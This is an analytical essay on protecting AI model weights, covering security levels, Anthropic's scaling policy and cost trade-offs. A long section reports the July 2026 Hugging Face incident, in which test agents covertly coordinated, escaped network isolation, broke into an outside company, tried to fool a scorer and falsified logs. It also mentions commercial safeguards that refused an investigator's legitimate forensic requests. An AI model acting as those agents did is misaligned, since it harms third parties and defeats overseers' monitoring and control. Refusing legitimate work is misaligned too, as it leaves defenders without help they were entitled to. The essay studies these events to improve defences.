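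Estimates of the leading developers' security have risen since 2024, though they come from outsiders. Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in his talk that most were between SL2 and SL3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put every company below SL3. By 2026 the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, and therefore inadequate against attackers with greater resources.

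These are informal judgements rather than audits, and the apparent progress may partly reflect differences between the people making them. The developers know more, but they have good reasons not to publish details of their weaknesses. Their public frameworks mostly state targets, which companies can miss or revise. Google, for example, recommends SL4 for a model that can replace its research teams, but an outsider cannot infer from this what level Google has reached.

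The measures needed for SL3 can also change, because AI can make attackers more capable. RAND's experts rated what criminals could do in 2024, before models could find and exploit serious software flaws as well as they do now. A criminal group with a strong model might now carry out operations that once required a state. Defenders can use the same models, but a developer should not assume that measures chosen to stop criminals in 2024 will still work in 2027.

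### What level 5 would require

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force set out to change this in March 2025. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, described it as about 40 people from across the industry who wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the group had about 100 technical members and had published the draft standard. Contributors to the draft include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse every requirement.

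The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can work for years and spend up to $1 billion. They also have a state's infrastructure and the access to systems that its agencies have built up over decades.

To resist such an attacker, Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no connection to the internet, where the developer trains its models and does its research. This network contains weight enclaves, which are small isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave stays within a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, so researchers cannot log in and experiment freely. Experiments designed by AI models run in confined systems outside the enclaves.

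The buildings resemble those that governments use for secret intelligence. They are shielded against electronic signals and have no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through two sets of interlocking doors, and at least two employees with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Anyone with a lower clearance needs an escort.

These rules would make some current practices difficult or impossible. Developers increasingly want to train a model in several data centres at once, which means moving enormous amounts of data between them. Under the draft, any transfer above the outbound limit has to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that such training may not be feasible.

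The draft also leaves some basic problems unsolved. A private company may not be able to vet its staff well enough without government help. Data from outside could contain hidden instructions or examples that corrupt a model, and nobody has a reliable way to detect them. It is unclear whether long-distance connections between sites can withstand an attack by a leading state, even with two layers of encryption from different suppliers.

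A commercial developer's main difficulty is that an isolated network cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that also wants to sell access needs to run a copy on machines with some outside connection. RAND did not believe that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It called for specialised hardware that would let customers use a model at SL5 without exposing the weights.

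Much of this takes years to build, so the task force wants companies to prepare before they decide whether they need it. It aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies.

### Can anyone keep out a leading state?

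Ladish called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it requires no new fundamental science. Engineers already know a lot about writing secure code and building secure systems, and they have made ordinary computers much harder to break into than they were in 2000. Companies have also shown they can build up their defences quickly. When Ladish worked at Anthropic in 2022, its whole security team was him and one colleague, both part-time. Two years later, the team had a few dozen people.

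But Ladish was far from confident that companies would solve the problem. He thought SL5 might take five years of research and about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that the budget figure was a guess. A company that spent this much would fall behind competitors that didn't. He expected commercial incentives to lead companies to reach SL3, and perhaps some to reach SL4, but no further. He also suspected that states had already stolen some weights, and thought this had not been catastrophic only because the models were not yet powerful enough.

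The theft of designs for the F-35 fighter supports the pessimists among RAND's experts. The United States had strong reason to protect the designs, having spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone. China still stole many of them, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the project. AI developers similarly depend on chip makers, software libraries and cloud providers. Capable states also have attack methods that outsiders don't know about, so defenders can't test their systems against them. A company is even less likely to stop its own government from stealing the weights, since that government can use legal and physical force.

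A more practical objection is that developers will not adopt measures strong enough to work, because isolation slows research, keeps products off the internet and rules out most suppliers. A company under pressure might install a weaker substitute and call it equivalent. There is little reason to dismiss this worry given the history of the if-then commitments, and Ladish's own account of the incentives supports it.

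The two sides disagree more about what states' success implies than about how often they succeed. Ladish accepted that advanced states can compromise almost any target, but emphasised that doing so is expensive because they rely on secret software flaws, which may take millions of dollars to replace once a victim discovers and repairs them. States therefore have to choose their targets carefully. RAND argued that each additional attack can cost much less than the development price suggests, because a state can use the same tools many times. Good monitoring makes reuse riskier, and so raises the cost of an attack even when it can't prevent one, because any attempt might expose a tool that also works elsewhere.

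Ladish's claim about fundamental science looks less certain at the highest security level, SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that defending against malicious data will require research breakthroughs, and they are unsure whether these will come. They also think governments may have to help with vetting. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes further and proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. SL5 is still a design goal that has not been demonstrated, and the third premise is unproven for the most determined states. The premise does not need to hold for those states if stopping everyone else is valuable enough.

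### The value of stopping some thieves

Suppose a developer with basic security faces the yearly risks of weight theft in the table below, which uses invented figures. The developer then introduces measures that work well against criminals and insiders, moderately well against mid-level states, and not at all against the most capable states.

| Thief | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
| --- | --- | --- |
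| Criminals | 30% | 3% |
| Insiders | 15% | 5% |
| Mid-level states | 20% | 15% |
| Top states | 25% | 25% |
| At least one theft | 64% | 41% |

If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in the first year is 1 − (0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75), or 64 percent. The new measures reduce it to 1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75), or 41 percent. That may seem a small reduction for a major security programme, particularly since a 41 percent yearly risk makes a theft within three years about 80 percent likely.

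But in the total, every theft counts as equally bad, and for most threat models it matters who has the weights. A criminal may sell them to anyone who pays, and a disgruntled employee may put them online. The chance that a criminal or an insider steals the weights falls from about 40 percent to 8 percent, while the chance that a state does falls only from 40 percent to 36 percent.

If states keep the models they steal to themselves, the same measures remove about 81 percent of the expected loss from a novice who wants to build a weapon with a stolen model, but only about 9 percent of the expected loss from a state that wants to catch up in AI research. In that case, the developer can get most of the available protection against the novice without stopping the most capable states.

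The higher figure assumes that states keep stolen weights secret. They might share them with allies or armed groups, or lose them to other thieves. If a quarter of state thefts led to a public leak, better security would cut the yearly chance of a public leak or a theft by a criminal or insider from 47 percent to 17 percent, a reduction of 64 percent. More capable attackers would also reduce the benefit. If AI made criminals as dangerous to this developer as mid-level states, the yearly chance of theft by criminals would rise from 3 to 15 percent. The chance of theft by a criminal or an insider would then be 19 percent rather than 8, with the same security.

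## Whether the benefit extends to threats nobody listed

Every thief considered so far had a known purpose, such as building a weapon or catching up in AI research. The fourth premise in the case for weight security is that threats nobody has listed yet are also likely to depend on access to the weights. Most of the argument for acting before the threats are known rests on this premise. It is hard to test directly, because any threat we could use as an example is no longer unlisted. Some indirect evidence comes from how the protection works, how the existing lists came about, and a serious incident that few people expected.

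### Protection without foresight

Weight security depends on who has permission to access the weights, which a developer can decide in advance, so it doesn't have to infer anyone's purpose. A filter on requests does, and it can be wrong in situations its designers didn't consider. In July 2026, Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse an attacker's commands while it was investigating a break-in. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

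The developer still has to predict which asset matters, though. Securing the weights does not address dangers from leaked algorithmic insights or from a model that is running where it should be.

Security also takes a long time to build. If building it takes longer than the warning a developer gets, the model is exposed for the difference, unless the developer stops using it. RAND estimated that reaching SL3 would take 6 to 12 months, so two months of warning would leave a gap of 4 to 10 months. For a threat that nobody has listed, the first warning may be the harm itself, in which case the gap is the full 6 to 12 months. More money doesn't necessarily close the gap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its training while it strengthened its research systems, at "significant cost and delays". Slow construction is a reason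 to start early only on measures that are likely to help.

Finally, a developer can relax restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary, but nobody can recall stolen weights. This matters for unlisted threats because people may discover a model's dangers long after its training. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident shows what a developer can do while it holds the only copies. The company shut down the model responsible for most of the attack, moved its checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. It reported that the weights were locked down by July 23, but then found another checkpoint from the same family still running and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI could not have corrected that oversight if the checkpoint had been running on a thief's machines.

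Suppose each year brings a 10 percent chance that someone discovers a serious new danger in a particular model. Over five years, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A developer with the only copies can respond to each discovery, but a thief can keep using the model. If an equally dangerous open-weight model appears after four months, however, the theft matters only if a discovery comes within those four months, and the chance of that is about 3 percent. The permanence of theft is therefore a strong argument for guarding a model only when public models will not soon match it. Restrictions also cause a permanent loss, because the developer can lift them later but cannot recover the benefits people missed in the meantime.

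### Six out of six

These arguments show how weight security could help against an unlisted threat, but not how often it would. One way to estimate the frequency is to extrapolate from listed threats. Karnofsky suggested weight security for all six dangerous capabilities on his list, so it may be needed for a seventh as well.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for predictions of this kind, now known as the rule of succession. Suppose something has happened s times in n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p, and every value of p seemed equally likely at the start. The chance that it happens in the next trial is then:

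Chance of another success = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

If each threat has an independent probability p of calling for weight security, the probability that all six do is p⁶. Averaging p from 0 to 1, weighted by p⁶, gives ∫p⁷dp / ∫p⁶dp = (1/8) / (1/7) = 7/8. On this calculation, the next threat has an 87.5 percent chance of calling for weight security.

That figure is too high, mainly because Karnofsky listed only threats that might need demanding mitigations such as weight security. Suppose only half of all serious threats depend on stolen weights, but those threats have a 90 percent chance of being listed, compared with 10 percent for the others. Then 90 percent of the listed threats will depend on stolen weights, and in a list of six, all six will do so 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). It is therefore unsurprising that all six listed threats depend on stolen weights, even if only half of all serious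 threats do.

The way Karnofsky looked for threats had the same effect. He asked what risks would arise if a model with a human expert's abilities "could be copied, run at scale, and deployed to many users". This is a sensible question, but it focuses on what people could do with a model, and so on dangers that get worse when the wrong people have it.

The six threats are not independent trials either. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and two concern cyberattacks, so the list covers only four subjects. Counting subjects instead of threats barely changes the answer, because four out of four gives 5/6. A bigger problem is that one author drew up the whole list after talking to people at AI companies, government institutes and similar places. If these people shared a blind spot, it would affect every entry.

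The score is also generous, because Karnofsky's call for weight security was conditional for both cyber capabilities and persuasion. If only the unconditional cases count as successes, the rule gives (3 + 1) / (6 + 2), or one half. That isn't a reliable estimate either, but the drop from 7/8 shows how much the result depends on what counts as a success.

Even a fair sample of listed threats could mislead, because the unlisted threats are the ones people overlooked. A terrorist with a stolen model is easier to imagine than a harm that involves no thief and no plan. If threats that are harder to imagine are also less likely to involve theft, judging by the listed threats will overstate the value of weight security, however many are listed.

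Weight security can still be the better choice if the figure is well below 7/8. In the earlier minimax regret example, the broad measure became the better choice once it removed about 21 percent of the unlisted loss. If it removes 40 percent of any loss it can affect, it must be able to affect about 53 percent of the unlisted loss. At one half, the two measures are nearly tied, with a largest regret of 18 for the broad measure and 17 for the narrow one. The losses in the example were invented, but they show that the difference between 7/8 and 1/2 could change which measure a developer should choose.

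Karnofsky ended his paper with some capabilities he had left off the main list. One entry covered planning, coordination and evading oversight. He thought these might let AI systems work together on large operations and create hard-to-predict risks, and something very similar happened nineteen months later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI gave each task to an agent, a copy of a model that can use tools and work for a long time without supervision. It intended the agents to work separately and gave them no direct internet access.

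The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. They then exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single place to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

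The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about the test's automated scorer, although OpenAI had first said that they were after the solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from reading about the test online that the scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for a way to deceive it, which is a stranger motive than theft or sabotage. Hundreds of agents had attacked another company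 to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, and OpenAI says that the attack did not raise their scores.

The investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between July 7 and 13. The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so most claims about what would have prevented the attack come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed.

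People had foreseen some parts of this danger. OpenAI had designed its network controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, so it had considered that a model might try to reach places it shouldn't. Researchers had known for at least a decade about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. But apparently nobody had planned for agents in separate tests to work together and attack an outside company because of a mistaken belief about scoring. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented in its first disclosure, and one of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident is an imperfect example of an unlisted threat because only the combination was new. Many future surprises will probably also combine familiar parts in new ways.

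Signs of the danger also appeared before anyone understood it. An agent left the first request for help on the shared service on May 12, 60 days before the break-in. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board, but the staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders rebuilt it and removed the known weaknesses, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge did not realise the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

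An if-then commitment needs someone to recognise that the "if" has happened. In this case, staff had several pieces of evidence and still treated the problem as a faulty service rather than a group of agents evading control. This strengthens the case for protections that are already in place when a threat appears and don't depend on anyone recognising it.

Other developers have had trouble with their agents too. ITPro reports that Anthropic has admitted misbehaviour by its agents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving major developers.

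### What would have stopped the agents

Weight security would not have prevented the break-in, since the agents didn't need to take weights out of OpenAI. Its main value came afterwards, when OpenAI could withdraw the model. Keeping the weights private also stops criminals from using this model for deliberate attacks, although OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

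A cap on outbound data would also have done little to stop the attack, at least at the rates that protect weights. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. If each event had required 10 kilobytes of outgoing data (an invented figure), the total would be 170 megabytes. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending that much takes 28 minutes, while sending a one-terabyte file of weights takes 116 days.

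Limits on where data can go are more relevant. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through the shared software service, which had its own connection. Complete isolation, with the necessary software copied in beforehand, would have removed that route. The draft standard for SL5 proposes such a network to protect weights, so a developer that built one for that reason would probably have prevented this attack too. OpenAI has since begun to put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work and to block indirect routes to the internet as well as direct ones.

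Isolation shares the main advantage of weight security, which is that it doesn't depend on knowing what the agents want. It would block an agent trying to deceive a scorer as well as one trying to copy itself. But it does depend on knowing every connection, and the July attack succeeded through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the shared service knew about.

Monitoring might have stopped the agents earlier. OpenAI had systems that read models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed what they were doing quite openly. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, and it used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. The claim is therefore weaker evidence that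 monitoring would catch other kinds of misconduct.

An alert also has to lead to a decision. Staff let testing continue after one alert in June and resume after another in July. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. It aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. That would be fast enough to interrupt a 13-hour escalation if the monitor detects it near the beginning.

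Logs are useful only if the agents cannot alter them. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples it saw were small tests, though it could not rule out having missed larger ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. Whether or not they do, the developer should record actions somewhere the agents cannot reach.

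Hugging Face's defences are the clearest example of success against an attacker nobody had identified. According to ITPro, the company's AI-based anomaly detection flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face contained it and cut off the agents' access without knowing which model was behind the attack or that its purpose was to fool a scorer. The success was only partial, because the agents had already spent a weekend inside its systems.

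Safeguards that most people would call narrow might have helped too. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software around its public product could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. These safeguards were absent because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

The July incident shows that a measure can be robust to an unforeseen motive or actor and still miss an unforeseen route. If the agents had tried to steal OpenAI's weights to impress a scorer, good weight security would have resisted them just as it resists a spy. In this serious case, however, they did harm without moving the weights, so weight security was irrelevant. The fourth premise should therefore be about routes. Weight security will help against an unlisted threat if the threat depends on someone copying the weights,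 though it may still fail to stop a theft by a method the defenders did not plan for.

### A test for claims of robustness

The most serious objection to this argument is that "it helps against unknown threats" can justify any measure. A security department can use it to demand a larger budget, and a company can use it to keep its research secret from critics. No event could prove them wrong, because if the measure doesn't help in the next crisis, they can say it was meant for another that hasn't happened yet.

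The same reasoning also supports the opposite policy. When OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", with broad access to AI for every defender. His company had just used an open-weight model to investigate an attack nobody had predicted. He could argue that publishing weights is the robust choice, because defenders will need capable models for emergencies they cannot foresee. An appeal to unknown threats cannot settle whether he or Karnofsky is right.

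The objection defeats vague claims of robustness, but a claim can be more specific. Whoever makes it should name the step the measure blocks, which excludes measures that are supposed to help in some unexplained way. They should also say in advance what would count as a miss, so that other people have a chance to show the claim is wrong. The measures involved in the July incident can all meet both requirements.

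| Measure | Step it should block | What would count as a miss | Outcome in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight security | Copying the weights without permission | Serious harm from a model still on the developer's computers, or from an equivalent model obtained by other means, such as distillation | Miss |
| Cap on outbound data | Sending out very large files | Serious harm that needs only small messages | Miss at the rates that protect weights |
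| Network isolation | Reaching outside systems | An agent that gets out, directly or through a shared service | Miss, because a shared service was connected to the internet |
| Monitoring with authority to stop work | Continuing after the first signs of misconduct | Misconduct that causes no alert, or an alert that nobody acts on in time | Miss: earlier alerts did not stop the tests, and OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on them |

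Delangue's position could also pass the test. Broad access should block the step in which an attacker exploits a weakness before defenders can find and repair it. A miss would be an attack with a published model that defenders could not stop even though they had the same model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts passes too, but its stated priority of finding "general techniques" against unforeseen misalignment doesn't yet, because it specifies neither a step to block nor what would count as a miss.

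A miss reduces the share of unlisted threats that people can reasonably claim a measure covers, but it doesn't show that the measure is worthless. With enough incidents, people could estimate that share from events instead of from a list of imagined threats. Public incidents would probably make weight security look worse than it is, because a spy who gives up leaves no record and governments keep many successful thefts secret. METR's 44 incidents would be particularly unsuitable because they all involve misbehaving agents. The developer also has to define a miss before the event. Otherwise it could count July 2026 as a success for weight security because nobody stole the weights.

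## What security costs, and which kind should come first

The last premise in the case for weight security is that it is not too burdensome and makes no threat much worse. Anthropic has tried to meet a fixed security standard and has published a good deal about its plans and how they changed. Karnofsky, whose remark about robust mitigations began the argument, advised the company on this work and joined it full-time in January 2025. The experience made him doubt that developers should prioritize weight security over other kinds of security.

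### The price of slower research

Security costs money for staff, equipment and buildings, but developers seldom publish the figures. Ladish's guess that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget is one of the few numbers available. Lost time is probably a larger burden than the expense. The controls listed on Anthropic's policy page (2026) require an employee who needs the weights to confirm the request on a hardware device, give a reason and get approval for temporary access. A researcher who does this five times a week and waits half an hour each time would spend about 6 percent of a 40-hour week waiting. Researchers who can work through an interface that never exposes the weights lose almost no time, so good tools can prevent much of the delay.

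In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model from that month to January, which gives a clearer view of how much time and staff security can take. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect weights against theft. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that well over 100 people are moving, in addition to dozens who had already moved from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and replaced some outside software with its own.

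Weight security accounts for only part of this, since the delay also gives the company time to work on alignment. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, which it attributed to improving protection against weight theft. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

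Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. The blog post puts the rise at about 7 percent but notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay. The share price is a poor measure of the delay's cost anyway, because investors may value a reputation for safety or expect sales to hold up while research falls behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delays in launching models "costly", according to Scripps News.

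For a developer in a race, one useful measure of cost is how quickly it loses its lead. Suppose security slows its research by a share s while its rivals carry on as before. If it starts with a lead of L months:

Months until rivals catch up = L / s

If security measures slow a developer with a four-month lead by 10 percent, rivals catch up after 40 months. If they slow it by a third, rivals catch up after 12 months. A complete stop of six weeks uses up more than a third of the lead.

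Security also protects the developer's lead, because a rival state that steals the weights closes the gap immediately. In the earlier example with invented figures, measures aimed mainly at criminals and insiders reduced the yearly chance of theft by a state from 40 percent to 36 percent. If such a theft would erase a four-month lead, the measures preserve an average of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 months of lead per year, or about five days. If they slow research by more than about 1.3 percent, the developer loses more time than they save.

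The same measures cut the chance of theft by a criminal or an insider from 40 percent to 8 percent, but much of that benefit goes to people outside the company whom a thief might have harmed. A developer that considers only its competitive position may therefore buy too little security, even if the total benefit far exceeds the cost.

### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and specified which level a model needed once it had certain capabilities. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It included a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft.

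In October 2024 the company listed 17 kinds of security control it planned for ASL-3. Only four mention the weights, including a plan to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The others are general measures, such as prompt software updates, vetted hardware suppliers, central logs and sweeps for surveillance devices. The list does not include outbound limits, which cap how quickly data can leave a system. But according to Karnofsky, the work came to focus on a handful of measures, especially those limits.

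The policy did get Anthropic's security team more people. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky recalled that the team asked for them immediately after the company adopted the policy, because it could not meet the requirements otherwise.

Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet shortly before meeting it. Version 2.2 of the policy, released on May 14, 2025, took sophisticated insiders out of the standard's scope. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it activated ASL-3 the same month.

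Karnofsky says people had disagreed about the goal. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should not be able to steal the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic for the time they had. He thinks Anthropic probably meets the easier standard even without outbound limits.

If he is right, the company put much of its effort into a measure it didn't need in order to comply. Karnofsky still considers outbound limits a reasonable bet, and they could help against the insiders whom version 2.2 left out. The limits also don't depend on who is trying to take the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among its safeguards against misaligned models, along with isolation during tests and reviews of code changes.

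The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, looked much harder to reach. Anthropic had left them mostly undefined, but people generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes. In early 2026, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of new models so severely that the effect would be similar.

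On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it had introduced ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that higher levels might be impossible unless other developers and governments acted too. As an example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. The new policy dropped the pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

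Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it now lists SL4, RAND's standard for stopping most state operations, only among its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with a high standard that it could lower if competitors did not match it, but it now begins with a lower one and will go further if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is comparable.

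Three more revisions came out by the end of May, and none restored the pledge. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic now publishes goals instead of firm commitments and reports its progress towards them. One goal was to develop an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company achieved this on October 6, almost three months early. The goals vary a great deal in difficulty. Another, which Anthropic had met by April, was to launch ambitious research projects on information security,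 which is much easier than preventing a state from stealing the weights.

### Karnofsky's second thoughts

Karnofsky still considers weight security extremely important. But he now has a better sense of how hard it is to achieve against the strongest attackers, which has affected his view of what to do first.

In the 2025 interview, he gave weight security as an example of companies making unreasonable commitments. He argued that a lone terrorist who can steal a model, retrain it and run it must already have a lot of resources, and probably has an easier way to do harm. In December 2024, however, he had named a terrorist individual or group as the thief to stop when the threat was basic weapons advice. The new argument is persuasive about the lone terrorist, but somebody else could steal the weights and publish them, as happened with LLaMA. The threat model therefore still justifies enough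 security to stop a criminal or a disgruntled employee, though perhaps not much more.

He also distinguished two aims of security. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, such as weights, from an attacker. Integrity means preventing sabotage or tampering, such as training a model to secretly obey someone else. Karnofsky imagined ten companies with similar models. If only one or even three of them have excellent protection against theft, the world gains very little, because a state can steal from one of the others. If an attacker tampers with seven of the ten models, the remaining three are still extremely valuable.

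Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of success against each unprotected company and no chance against a fully protected one. The table shows what happens as more of the ten companies become fully protected.

| Protected companies | Chance that at least one model gets stolen | Expected number of models free of tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 6.5 |
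| 9 | 50% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

Protection against theft brings almost all its benefit when the last few companies adopt it, whereas each company that protects its models against tampering adds the same benefit. Protection against tampering may also become more important as models do more AI research, since a misaligned model could hide loyalties in its successors. Many controls protect against both, but a limit on outbound data, for example, doesn't stop an attacker from altering a model in place.

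This argument depends on the companies having similar models. If one is several months ahead, only its weights provide the newest capabilities, so protecting them brings the full benefit at once. Such leads do occur, and *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a statement by Amodei that Anthropic had been several months ahead when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Integrity also has a weakest-link problem, because one widely used model with a hidden loyalty could do great harm even if nine others are sound.

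By February 2026 Karnofsky also worried that the emphasis on weights had led Anthropic to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements across the company that help against many threats. He asked whether impressive protection for the weights was worth more than broader but less impressive security.

The robustness argument can also be applied to weight security, its standard example. Weight security is broad compared with a filter for questions about nerve agents, but narrow compared with a programme that fixes faults in all of a company's systems. Suppose the general programme would remove 15 percent of every loss that security can affect, and a weight programme of the same cost would remove 40 percent of the losses that involve stolen weights. The weight programme is then better only if stolen weights account for more than 37.5 percent (0.15 / 0.40) of all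 the losses that security can affect.

Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but some evidence suggests that developers had neglected ordinary security. Anthropic was still finding thousands of security issues three years after it published its first policy, though the figure of 18,000 doesn't measure how serious they were. Better general security, unlike better weight security, might also have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

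There are also reasons to be careful with Karnofsky's conclusion. He now works for Anthropic and has a financial interest in it, and his new view supports lighter obligations for the company. Readers can judge his arguments for themselves, but they have to rely on his word for what happened inside the company. General security may also leave the weights exposed to an attacker who gets past it, and a developer cannot undo a theft.

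The choice is less stark in practice, because most of the controls planned for ASL-3 were general ones. Software updates, access controls and reliable logs come first on either view, because weight security fails without them. Keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people read them takes little effort, so a developer can do this alongside the general controls. The dispute is about what to do next. Limits on outbound traffic are worth the effort for a model with no public equivalent, especially if the developer uses it mainly internally. A developer whose competitors have similar models would probably do better to spend that effort on integrity and on the rest of its systems.

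### A sound measure and an unsound promise

Karnofsky also changed his mind about promises, and now thinks they work best when the target is ambitious but achievable, as he believes the ASL-3 target for jailbreak resistance was. The later security standards came from asking what would make the risk low, with little regard for whether anyone could meet them. According to Karnofsky, staff who tried to prepare for ASL-4 could either pursue projects that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline was far away.

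The promise also gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude from its tests that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had might force the company to stop development. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure. Such pressure is a serious fault in an if-then commitment, which depends on honest reporting.

A security measure can therefore be robust while a promise to reach a certain level by a certain time is not. Let p be the probability that the developer can reach the promised level in time. If it can, the promise adds a benefit G, because it makes people work harder. If it can't, the promise causes a harm H, either because the developer has to stop while competitors continue or because it breaks its word. The promise is worth making if:

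p × G > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (G + H)

If G is 10 and H is 40, p has to be above 80 percent. A developer that builds the same security without the promise gives up G but does not risk H.

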